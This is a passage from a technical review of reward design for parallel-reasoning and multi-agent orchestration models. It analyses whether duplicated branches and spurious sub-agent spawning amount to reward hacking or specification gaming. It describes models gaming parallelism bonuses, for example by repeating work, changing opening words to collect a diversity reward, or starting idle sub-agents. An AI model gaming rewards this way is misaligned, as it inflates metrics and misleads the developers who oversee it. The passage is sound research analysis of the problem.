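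They also published an answer in which, by their account, two threads largely duplicate each other. The question is how many zeros 42! ends in, which requires counting how many times 5 divides 42!. They say one thread should have done this calculation while the other checked the method on smaller numbers, but both threads did both.

The condensed answer they printed shows less overlap. One thread finds that 5 divides 42! nine times, and the other applies the method only to 10! and 25!. The model then starts two more threads, one of which reaches nine again by listing the multiples of 5, while the other counts the factors of 2. The main repetition is therefore between an earlier thread and a later one that could read its result, so hidden text cannot explain it. The full answer may contain the overlap they described, because the condensed version could have left it out.

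An answer that Lian and colleagues present as a success contains similar repetition. The problem is to evaluate a product of two sines. In the first pair of threads, one tries algebra and the other calculates numerically that the product is about 0.09. In the second pair, one thread derives exactly 0.09 and the other repeats the numerical calculation. They describe this as double-checking. The repeated calculation probably adds little delay, because it runs at the same time as the exact one, but it adds to the total that determines the bonus.

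Lian and colleagues attributed the 42! example to weak instruction following. The final answer was correct, so a similar response would also have earned the bonus during training. A single example cannot show whether reinforcement learning encouraged the repetition or the model had already learned it from the supervised examples. Counting overlapping threads before and after reinforcement learning would help settle this, but they reported no such count.

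### Rewarding parallel structure

Without a reward for parallelism, a model may stop using it. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explore several paths through a problem before summarising them. They aimed mainly for better answers and did not measure speed. They first taught the format with supervised fine-tuning on easy problems, after which 95.6% of the model's answers used parallel paths. They then used reinforcement learning on harder problems and compared three rewards for a version whose paths could not attend to one another.

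| Reward | Answers with parallel paths | AIME25 | AIME24 | AMC23 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Parallel structure | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

The last four columns give accuracy on sets of mathematics problems. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model largely stopped using parallel paths. Rewarding parallel structure brought them back but lowered accuracy on three of the four sets, by more than ten points on AMC23. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to favour form over correct reasoning.

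Their compromise used the correctness reward for eight of every ten training steps. In the other two, a correct answer received 1.2 if the response used at least one parallel block and 1.0 if it didn't, and a wrong answer received −1. This restored most of the parallel structure with a smaller loss of accuracy, and the model scored higher on two of the sets than it did with either of the other rewards.

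One block is enough to receive this bonus, and adding more does not increase it. This removes the incentive to add branches, which ThreadWeaver's reward creates below its cap. But the bonus does not depend on what the block contains, so a block with two identical paths still qualifies.

Zheng and colleagues also found that parallel blocks moved towards the end of the answer as training continued. Early in training, the model used parallel paths to search for a solution. Later, it solved the problem in a single sequence first and then used the paths to check the result. Zheng and colleagues interpreted this change as a way of avoiding risk to the final answer. The checks can catch mistakes, but they go over work the model has already done, and they lengthen the critical path because they come after the solution.

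### Rewarding only correct answers

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, measured the overlap between paths directly. They reproduced Parallel-R1 with rewards based on the final answer and took 1,156 parallel blocks, each with two paths, from step 200 of training. GPT-5-mini compared the paths' approach, structure, mathematical technique and style, and gave 61.8% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9. In one example, both paths used the same observation about the alignment of vertices to reach a probability of 1/8, in slightly different words.

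This is the most direct measurement of redundancy in any of these systems, although it depends on one model's judgement. It covers only a single point in training, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning increased the overlap or whether the overlap was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

Qian and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning causes the redundancy. A reward for the final answer does not depend on whether the paths differ. The same model generates every path, so training reinforces whichever approach most reliably gives the right answer, and all the paths converge on it.

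The argument does not always hold, because a reward for correctness alone can favour different paths. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves 50%, and their successes are independent. If two paths both use the better method and always succeed or fail together, they solve 60% between them. If each path uses a different method, they solve 80%, provided that the model can recognise the correct result when it summarises them. The incentive to use different methods disappears when the model cannot tell which result is right, or when it already solves nearly every problem with one method. Even where the incentive exists, paths that start from the same text and can't see one another need some cue, such as a plan, to choose different methods.

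In *Native Parallel Reasoner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model write a one-sentence strategy for each branch before starting it. The final stage of training gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed or parallelism. The model averaged 65.0% over eight sets of reasoning problems, compared with 62.0% for a version trained by sequential reinforcement learning.

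Unlike Parallel-R1 under the correctness reward, this model used parallel structure in every test answer, probably because Wu and colleagues removed badly structured attempts before scoring, so the model learned only from attempts in the parallel format. The "100% genuine parallelism" they describe is the share of answers that contain parallel reasoning, and they did not report how much the branches overlap.

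The reward neither encourages nor discourages duplication, since a correct answer earns +1 whether its branches divide the work or repeat it. The reported speedup does not measure duplication either. On AIME25, the model generated 2,980 tokens per second, 4.6 times the sequential version's 647, but that rate includes any duplicate tokens.

Wu and colleagues noticed repetition within individual branches and applied a mild penalty to repeated tokens during generation, only inside the branches. This could reduce repetition within a branch, but it does not compare branches with each other.

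They also corrected how their software enforced its length limit. The earlier version counted only the longest branch, so attempts could exceed the intended total, and duplicates in shorter branches did not count toward the limit. When the limit covers all branches, as it also does in ThreadWeaver, duplicates use up tokens that the model may need to finish the problem. This discourages repetition on hard problems but has little effect on answers that end well below the limit.

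### Penalising a long critical path

Lian and colleagues considered a direct penalty on the length of the longest thread. They decided against it because token counts are on a different scale from the correctness reward, and a badly scaled penalty could punish long reasoning that a problem really needs. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the difference in scale in *Parason* by measuring each attempt's critical path in standard deviations from the average. A wrong answer scores −1, and a correct one scores

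reward = 1 + 2 × (−α·z + β₁·s + β₂·t + capped bonus)

The variable z is the standardised length of the critical path, and the last term has the same form as ThreadWeaver's bonus. The variables s and t are the standardised shares of the text in subtask and trial branches. Each subtask branch does a necessary part of the work, while trial branches try alternative approaches, some of which will fail. With α = 0.1, a critical path one standard deviation longer than average reduces the reward for a correct answer by 0.2 points, a tenth of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

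Zhang and colleagues trained models with six settings of the branch incentives, each with and without the latency penalty. The table shows three of the settings. Accuracy is the average over AIME24, AIME25 and MATH500. The total is estimated by multiplying the critical path by the ratio.

| Training | Latency penalty | Critical path | Ratio of total to critical path | Estimated total | Accuracy |
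|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 14,100 | 1.27 | 17,900 | 78.3% |
| Subtask incentive 0.05 | no | 16,600 | 1.75 | 29,100 | 80.3% |
| Subtask incentive 0.05 | yes | 13,200 | 1.60 | 21,100 | 78.0% |
| Subtask incentive 0.10 | no | 15,400 | 1.73 | 26,600 | 80.1% |
| Subtask incentive 0.10 | yes | 14,300 | 1.74 | 24,900 | 78.0% |
| Trial incentive 0.10 | no | 15,700 | 1.71 | 26,800 | 80.4% |
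| Trial incentive 0.10 | yes | 14,500 | 1.72 | 24,900 | 80.3% |

Without the penalty on the critical path, all six settings produced a longer path than supervised fine-tuning alone, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that subtask rewards reduce latency. Adding the penalty shortened the path in every case, by 1,100 to 3,400 tokens, whereas a bonus based on η cannot guarantee a shorter path. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.3 points with the penalty, so some of the text it removes is useful.

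The penalty has no effect on duplicates in shorter branches, and the branch incentives encourage them. Suppose an answer has 5,000 tokens in the main thread and 10,000 in branches. Adding 5,000 duplicate tokens to branches off the critical path raises the branches' share of the text from 67% to 75%. It can also raise the capped bonus, and it lowers no term in the reward.

The model trained with the stronger subtask incentive and the penalty wrote about 39% more text than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but its critical path was slightly longer and its accuracy slightly lower. The additional text may have been redundant, since neither measure improved, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether it was repetitive.

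The subtask incentive looks better under tight limits on the critical path. When Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 2,048 tokens, the model with only supervised fine-tuning solved 16.8% of the AIME24 problems, while a model trained with the stronger subtask incentive solved 34.7%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, they solved 41.8% and 60.3%, respectively. Reinforcement learning may have improved the reasoning in other ways, but gains this large would be surprising if the branches were mostly redundant.

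Trial branches make waste harder to identify from token counts, because failed attempts are a normal part of searching for a solution. Zhang and colleagues classified 65.5% of the parallelisable steps in DeepSeek-V4's reasoning on the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam as trials. Three branches that try different methods may all be worth running even if only one succeeds, but they could use exactly as many tokens as three that try the same method and fail for the same reason.

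### Rewarding branches for being different

Qian and colleagues added a reward term equal to the share of pairs of paths whose opening tokens differ. It is 0 if all the paths start identically and 1 if they all start differently. They compared the openings because each token influences the ones after it, so an early difference may lead to a different method.

They had also tried comparing the words in whole paths, but the results were unsatisfactory. Two paths that use the same method can look different if their length or vocabulary differs, so this measure can reward paraphrasing. Having another model judge the similarity would compare meaning more directly, but they considered this open to reward hacking and thought it would require too much compute during training.

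A model could also easily game the opening tokens by beginning one path with "First" and another with "To start", then writing the same solution in both. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings do not guarantee different strategies. To limit this problem, they used the full reward in only two of every ten training steps and rewarded only correctness in the other eight. They reported higher accuracy on mathematics problems than earlier parallel methods.

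## Rewards for parallel agents

Developers also use parallelism bonuses to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or running programs. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, describes Agent Swarm, in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. The orchestrator corresponds to PASTA's main thread and the sub-agents to its branches.

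Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training. Moonshot froze them because the final result doesn't reliably show how well each agent performed. The answer can be right even though one sub-agent failed, or wrong even though most of them did well. As a result, the sub-agents cannot learn to avoid repeating one another's work. Each works in its own context and sends only its results to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator has to prevent overlap through the subtasks it assigns.

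### Two opposite failures

Moonshot's researchers designed the reward to avoid two failures. One is serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything with a single agent, although it could start others. This can easily happen early in training, because delegating badly earns less reward than working alone, and an orchestrator that stops delegating can't learn to do it better. Parallel-R1's model similarly stopped using most of its parallel paths when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

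A bonus for starting sub-agents prevents serial collapse but invites the second failure, spurious parallelism. Here the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which raises the measures of parallelism. Moonshot calls this reward hacking. The full reward has three terms:

reward = w₁ · parallelism + w₂ · completion + performance

The parallelism term rewards starting sub-agents. The completion term rewards the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks, and Moonshot added it to prevent spurious parallelism. The performance term scores the final result. The weights on the first two terms, w₁ and w₂, fall to zero during training, so only the performance term counts by the end.

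*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey of orchestration training, uses this reward as its main worked example. It calls the second failure pseudo-parallelism, defines it as starting sub-agents that do no useful work to collect a bonus, and classifies it as one of five kinds of reward hacking specific to groups of agents. Another is free-riding, where an agent contributes almost nothing but shares the group's reward. Neither description fits well when a sub-agent competently repeats another's work.

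The survey also describes the parallelism term as a reward for speedup over serial work, whereas Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for starting sub-agents. The difference matters because duplicate sub-agents add to the number started without increasing the speedup.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also limited how long a task could take, counting critical steps instead of total steps. The orchestrator works in stages. In each stage it takes an action itself, usually a single step, and that action may start a group of sub-agents. The stage lasts until the slowest sub-agent in the group has finished:

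critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the task is to look up one fact about each of 30 companies. Each lookup takes two steps, starting a group of sub-agents takes one, and writing the answer takes one.

| Plan | Sub-agents | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does every lookup | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Three sub-agents take 10 companies each | 3 | 62 | 22 |
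| Three sub-agents take 20, 5 and 5 companies | 3 | 62 | 42 |
| Six sub-agents take 10 each, so every company is covered twice | 6 | 122 | 22 |
| Three sub-agents each take all 30 companies | 3 | 182 | 62 |
| Ten sub-agents do one trivial step each, then the orchestrator does every lookup | 10 | 72 | 63 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, only the two plans that need 22 can finish. The limit rules out working alone, dividing the work unevenly, giving every sub-agent the whole task, and starting sub-agents without giving them useful work. Moonshot also chose training tasks, such as searches across many sources, that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, but did not tell the model to work in parallel.

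But the limit still allows the plan that covers every company twice. Its duplicate sub-agents run alongside the useful ones, like the short duplicate branches in PASTA's invented answer C, so they double the work without adding a critical step.

### Whether duplicates pay

The completion term does not rule out this plan either. If two sub-agents look up the same ten companies and both finish, both subtasks count as complete. The term penalises subtasks that sub-agents cannot finish, but an orchestrator can score well on it by assigning trivial or repeated ones.

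Moonshot's report does not give formulas for the two bonuses, so this example assumes that the parallelism term is 0.1 per sub-agent up to a maximum of 1, both weights start at 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. The plan with three useful sub-agents then earns 1 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 1.26. The plan that does everything twice earns 1.32, so the reward favours duplication early in training. Ten trivial sub-agents earn 0.4 even if the task fails, because the bonuses do not depend on a correct answer. This may be the highest reward available on a task that the orchestrator cannot yet solve.

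Fading the weights removes this incentive, as long as training does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Lian and colleagues did divide them in one version of ThreadWeaver. With that division, fading would have no effect on a group whose attempts are all correct until the weights reached exactly zero. Moonshot's training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing, so in the example, cutting the weights to a tenth cuts the advantage of duplication from 0.06 to 0.006, while the reward for a correct answer stays at 1.

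Once the weights reach zero, the reward for duplication is gone, but there is still no direct penalty for it. An orchestrator that has picked up the habit would need some other reason to drop it, and the design offers a few weak ones:

- Duplicates can delay the answer if the length of the work is unpredictable, because each stage waits for its slowest sub-agent. If every sub-agent has a 5% chance of running far over, a group of three overruns 14% of the time and a group of six 26%.
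- Duplicates can take the place of useful work. The Kimi launch announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents, so on a very large search, two that cover the same ground may leave something else unsearched.
- The orchestrator has to read every result, and repeated results take up space in its context.

None of these matters much on a task of moderate size. Repetition can also improve the final result, since two sub-agents that look up the same fact can expose each other's mistakes. The performance term would then reward the duplicates, which is appropriate if the accuracy is worth the extra computation.

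A more direct deterrent is to penalise all the work. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator with frozen helpers, but subtracts a penalty for execution from its reward for performance and well-formed plans. Under such a reward, covering every company twice would about double the penalty, whether or not it caused a delay. By contrast, *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gives a bonus when the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. Repeated calls can help to reach it, though the reward also includes an efficiency term.

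If a penalty on work removed all redundancy, it would also remove the spare agents that are useful when others fail. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) tested the effect of such failures on a task of crafting tools in a simulated world. With a 90% probability that agents would drop out, a group of 12 kept an average reward of about 33, compared with 19 for a group of three.

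### What Moonshot measured

On three benchmarks, Moonshot compared the trained swarm with the same model working as a single agent. BrowseComp consists of research questions that take many steps to answer, and WideSearch requires collecting many facts from different sources. The third is Moonshot's own and includes downloading large sets of files and reading more than 100 documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
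|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp partly reflects a weak baseline. A single agent can run out of context on long searches, and when Moonshot let it discard old material, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm could also do far more work in total, since each sub-agent had up to 100 steps of its own.

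On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. As the quality target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value. Duplicates cannot inflate this speedup, because the comparison is with a real single agent at equal quality. However, *Kimi K2.5* presents the range as execution time, while the Kimi announcement presents it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into time savings of up to 4.5 times. It is therefore uncertain how closely the reduction in steps matched the time saved.

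These results show that the orchestrator did not collapse into serial work and that its sub-agents were useful overall, but not how much of their work was repeated. A swarm can be accurate and fast even if its sub-agents duplicate each other's work. Moonshot's main results include no ablation of the reward, such as a model trained without the completion term, and no count of overlapping subtasks. The reward's effect on spurious parallelism is therefore part of the rationale for the design and not a measured result. The survey likewise found too little published detail on ablations to reproduce the training.

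Moonshot reported that accuracy and parallelism both rose gradually during training. If parallelism kept rising after the bonuses had faded, something other than the bonuses must have led the orchestrator to use more sub-agents. But Moonshot has not published the fading schedule, so the two curves don't show whether this happened.

The closest published ablation is in *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a model to make several tool calls at once. Part of the reward checks the calls against a graph of which tools depend on which. Without that part, the model finished in fewer turns, but its performance fell by 5.1 and 6.0 points on two benchmarks. The paper suggests that the model was making calls before their inputs were ready. The result supports checking how a model divides its work as well as how quickly it finishes, but it is not evidence about duplication.

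### SwarmBench

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) is an independent test of ten models as orchestrators. Each model had the same software and the same six smaller models to use as sub-agents. The eight tasks, with 50 examples each, include mathematics, downloading files, finding the cause of software failures and a treasure hunt on a hidden map. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer on its own, which largely ruled out serial collapse.

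Gao and colleagues measured parallelism in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is

gain = (time spent on all model calls + time spent on all tool calls) / actual time taken

Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate parallelism rate. Gao and colleagues concluded that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator structures the work, and that good structure means less waiting and repetition.

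The measure supports the point about waiting better than the point about repetition. Its numerator is the swarm's own work, so duplicates that run alongside other work raise the measure, just as they raise theoretical parallelism. If every step in the company example takes equally long, the plan with three useful sub-agents has a gain of 62 / 22 = 2.8. Covering every company twice raises the gain to 5.5 without saving any time. A plan that gives all three sub-agents the whole task has a gain of 2.9, although it is slower than a single agent.

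A high rate with a modest gain is therefore more likely to come from idle time than from parallel duplicates. Suppose five sub-agents are busy for half of a run and the orchestrator works alone for the other half. The rate is 5, because it ignores the second half, but the gain is 3. Repeated work would lower the gain only if it ran with less parallelism than the rest of the run. In the company example, a single sub-agent that redid all 30 lookups afterwards would reduce the gain from 2.8 to 1.5.

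Running many sub-agents did not make Kimi K2.5 accurate in this test either. It averaged 32.8 points over the eight tasks and ranked ninth of the ten models, while GPT-5.4 ranked first with 50.5. On the task built from WideSearch, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1, whereas Moonshot reported 79.0 for its own swarm on the full benchmark. The scores are not directly comparable because the sub-agents and software differed, but the gap suggests that much of the swarm's success depends on the setting in which Moonshot trained it. Kimi K2.5 did better at finding the causes of failures and at the treasure hunt, ranking second in both.

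Gao and colleagues also compared a swarm with a single agent on the same budget, a comparison missing from Moonshot's results. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the single agent scored 26.2 on writing long texts, and 31.3 with the swarm's budget. The swarm scored 40.5. Extra computation therefore explains only part of the gain, although the swarm could also use other models.

Overlap does count in the benchmark's scores for orchestration quality. A judge model rated how each orchestrator divided and assigned the work, with instructions to mark down repeated subproblems and sub-agents with overlapping responsibilities. Its ratings correlated fairly well with a human's (about 0.7 to 0.8). But each rating also covers other faults, such as vague instructions, so the ratings do not measure how often sub-agents repeated one another.

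### Swarms that learn together

More recent work measures repetition directly. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, published in November, trained swarms without an orchestrator. Four copies of a small model work on a task together, choose when to message one another and learn from a shared reward:

reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

A team succeeds if any member does, so adding agents doesn't increase the reward unless they help. The penalty for token use counts every token, including those off the critical path, so duplicated work lowers a successful team's reward. This training divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the incentive to use fewer tokens when every team succeeds.

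One of the tasks is to find the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, where each agent explores its own copy of the same maze. Jha and colleagues measured how much the agents' routes overlapped:

overlap = (V − U) / V

V is the sum of the rooms each agent visited, and U is the number of different rooms the team visited. Teams that could send messages had nearly half the overlap of teams trained without them, and found the exit in 89.6% of attempts compared with 70.3%. Some overlap is unavoidable because agents have to pass through the same corridors to reach different parts of the maze.

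Both kinds of team had the same reward, so the token penalty cannot explain the difference. Agents that could not communicate had the same reason to avoid repeated work but could not know what the others had searched. Moonshot's sub-agents are in a similar position, except that an orchestrator divides the work for them.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have contributed little to reducing overlap. Before it began, Jha and colleagues had fine-tuned the communicating teams on scripted examples in which agents announced each branch before exploring it and reported when they had finished it. After this fine-tuning, the teams already succeeded in 84.9% of attempts. During reinforcement learning, the share of announcements that duplicated a teammate's stayed at 16 to 17%, even though teams with more duplicates on the same maze found the exit less often.

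Many of these duplicates came at the start, when all four agents announced a branch before reading any messages. Forty percent of those first announcements repeated a teammate's, compared with 14% of later ones. The experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may learn to avoid such duplicates. Each condition was also tested with one training run.

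## Whether the repetition counts as specification gaming

Moonshot describes spurious parallelism as reward hacking. Jin and colleagues called PASTA's repetition a "pathology", as did Jin's thesis a year later, and mentioned reward hacking only to explain why they used a different judge in the final tests. Both faults combine high parallelism with little saving in time, but only Moonshot's training rewarded parallelism, and that difference affects which remedies are likely to work.

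### Two definitions

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming.

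Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account. They describe reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probability it gives to each possible answer. J₁(π) is the policy's average proxy reward and J₂(π) its average true reward. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

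J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This can happen with theoretical parallelism as the proxy and theoretical speedup as the true reward. In the invented answers used earlier, A divides its work well, while B repeats nearly the whole answer in each of three branches. Moving from A to B raises parallelism from 2.67 to 2.87 but lowers speedup from 2.50 to 1.00.

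The two measures would be unhackable if every possible answer to a prompt had the same length. Parallelism is T / C and speedup is S / C, so with T fixed, both rise only when the critical path C gets shorter. The fixed template in FastDriveCoT comes close to meeting this condition. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers can prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies, as a fixed length would, or by limiting how far training optimises the proxy.

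Without a restriction on the set of policies, nearly every proxy is hackable, even one that ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose three answers score 4, 2 and 1 on the proxy and 4, 3 and 1 on the true reward. A model that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half averages 2.5 on both. A model that always gives the middle answer averages 2 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward. The first model therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that can choose at random, a proxy avoids such conflicts only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

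Hackability is therefore too common to separate the cases in this field. It is also only a possibility: Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite an experimental study in which flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. To establish that hacking happened, three questions need answers:

- Did training optimise the measure?
- Did the measure rise?
- Did the real goal suffer?

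The first question matters because a proxy reward is the one "used for optimization" (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*). Their experiments also suggest how to answer the other two. They trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as mathematics problems whose ID number was the correct answer. They classed a model as hacking if it earned more reward than a model trained without the loophole, and an answer as hacked if it would have earned nothing with the loophole closed.

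The equivalent test for parallel decoding is to delete the duplicates and recompute the measure. The invented answer C has three useful branches and three duplicates, and its parallelism is 4.85. Without the duplicates and the main-thread tokens that start them, it is the same as A, which has a parallelism of 2.67. Duplication therefore accounts for almost half of C's parallelism.

### The cases compared

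ThreadWeaver has two rows in the table because one of its training runs went differently from the other.

| Case | Did training optimise parallelism? | Did parallelism rise? | Did the real goal suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA after supervised fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
| PASTA trained on a parallelism score | Yes, along with quality | Probably, but no figure published | Yes, speedup was poor |
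| ThreadWeaver, final version | Yes, through a capped bonus | Barely | No |
| ThreadWeaver, rewards divided by their standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with the final version |
| Kimi K2.5's spurious parallelism | Yes, until the bonus faded out | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |

Supervised fine-tuning never computed parallelism, so the early PASTA model had no measure to game, although its results alone look like gaming. People who read the parallelism measure as a sign of speed were misled.

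A measure can influence training by imitation if researchers use it to choose the examples. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned ThreadWeaver on 17,491 of the model's own attempts, which they had filtered for correct answers, valid structure, length and acceleration. The model therefore learned to imitate, token by token, attempts chosen partly for their acceleration. Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends towards a higher proxy reward as optimisation, and repeated filtering of this kind would qualify. Jin and colleagues describe no such filter for PASTA's examples, and they chose the training settings by the quality of the sequential baseline.

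The PASTA model trained on a parallelism score is a much better candidate for specification gaming. Jin and colleagues reported its quality and its poor speedup but not its parallelism, which probably rose, though this isn't proven. It is also unclear whether training slowed the model or just failed to speed it up, because the starting model already had almost no speedup. The comparison with the model trained on speedup is clearer, since that model was faster. Jin and colleagues had expected this result, but their knowing about the loophole doesn't rule out specification gaming.

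ThreadWeaver's final version had an incentive to duplicate work, but there is no clear evidence that it did. On AIME24, it was faster and slightly more accurate than the sequential baseline.

The run that divided rewards by their standard deviation is harder to classify. It earned a larger bonus than the final version but was less accurate and took more steps. Its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.5% after the model's first round of supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning seems to have left accuracy about the same rather than reducing it.

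The answer also depends on what counts as the proxy. The bonus rose, but the whole reward, which includes correctness, was about the same in both runs. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Here the algorithm seems to have been at fault, since Lian and colleagues solved the problem by removing the division, without changing the reward. They did not measure duplication in this run, so it may be a case of gaming that involved little repetition.

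For spurious parallelism, the answer to all three questions is yes, because Moonshot defined it as raising the measures of parallelism without meaningfully dividing the work. But *Kimi K2.5* does not report how often this happened, so it is a risk Moonshot designed against rather than a measured case. The finished model does not fit the description, since its swarm was more accurate than a single agent.

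A high parallelism rate is weak evidence that Moonshot's reward was gamed. On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once without saving the most time, which could be a lasting effect of the bonus. But Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, from a different company, also ran far more sub-agents at once than the remaining models. They suggested that both models readily work in parallel when the prompt offers it.

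The bonus carried a known risk. Krakovna and colleagues warn that rewarding steps towards a goal can change which strategy earns the most. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting green blocks along the course, circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly earned more than finishing the race. Potential-based bonuses avoid this because the agent loses on leaving a favourable position what it gained on reaching it, so going in circles earns nothing. A bonus for starting sub-agents is not potential-based. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that an orchestrator will later exploit any bonus strong enough to teach it to delegate early in training. On that view, Moonshot had to fade the bonus out.

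### What the real goal includes

Short duplicates are a borderline case. Under the strict definition, moving from answer A to answer C is hacking, because parallelism rises and speedup falls slightly. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser version that ignores differences in true reward below some threshold. If the threshold were half a point of speedup, the move from A to B would count as hacking but the move from A to C would not. But if the goal also includes saving computation, C is clearly worse than A.

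Some repetition also serves the goal, as when ThreadWeaver double-checked an exact calculation numerically. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. Counting duplicates would therefore not be enough to tell whether a model had gamed its reward, and we would also need to know whether the answers got worse without them.

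### The case for a wider usage

Some of what Krakovna and colleagues wrote supports counting the early PASTA model as well. Their definition refers to the specification of an objective, which need not be a numerical reward. They also use "task specification" to cover many parts of the development process, including the training environment. PASTA's example answers, tag language and attention mask could all be part of the specification in this sense. The early model followed the examples literally by dividing answers into branches, but missed the purpose of saving time.

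The invented example about the causes of a war strengthens this argument, because a model in that example would still sometimes repeat itself even if it had learned perfectly from its training answers. It would fully achieve the stated objective without producing the intended result.

The wider usage also suits people who have only a model's outputs and published scores. They may not know how its developers trained it, and a misleading score harms them just as much whatever the training method.

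The narrower usage is still more informative. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework, and that student is responding to a reward for correct answers. A student who writes repetitively because the textbook is repetitive is not exploiting anything. If every disappointing imitation counted as gaming, the term would cover most faults of fine-tuned models and no longer pick out those that get worse as optimisation gets stronger. Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning as a possible alternative to optimising rewards, which suggests that they regard its faults as a separate problem.

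Neither usage requires intent in the model. The formal definition only compares the average rewards of policies. Jin and colleagues used a program to compute the parallelism score of each completed answer, and training made higher-scoring answers more probable. If duplicates raise the score, training can make them more common even if nothing in the model represents the score or a plan to increase it. Wang and colleagues likewise identified hacked answers by testing them with the loophole closed or the hint changed, rather than by relying on the model's written reasoning, which often showed no sign of the hack.

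### How the cause affects the remedy

*AI Finds A Way* divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and developers have to change what they reward. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a loophole, and developers have to fix a bug or enforce a rule they had taken for granted.

The parallelism score is of the first kind, and replacing it with a speedup score produced a faster model. The length limit in *Native Parallel Reasoner* originally counted only the longest branch, which left a gap of the second kind.

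Revising a reward cannot fix a fault learned by imitation, because imitation training has no reward. If the examples and the mask are the cause, more training on the same examples would not remove the fault either. The direct remedies are to write examples for separate branches, use topic labels that divide the work more precisely, or let branches read one another. By contrast, when a model games a reward, further training tends to make the problem worse. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the true reward rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

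PASTA's preference stage reportedly reduced the repetition, even though optimising a score had not caused it. The stage also made training optimise a measure of efficiency, which made specification gaming possible for the first time.

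## How far the correction can be trusted

Nobody has retested PASTA's corrected models on new kinds of task, trained them for many more rounds, or fine-tuned them for another purpose. The best evidence on how well the correction would last comes from related research, most of it on models that reason in a single sequence.

### A judge that favours length

AI judges tend to give longer answers higher ratings. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's normal answers with its answers to the same questions when told to be concise or verbose. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against the normal ones, and the verbose answers won 64.3%.

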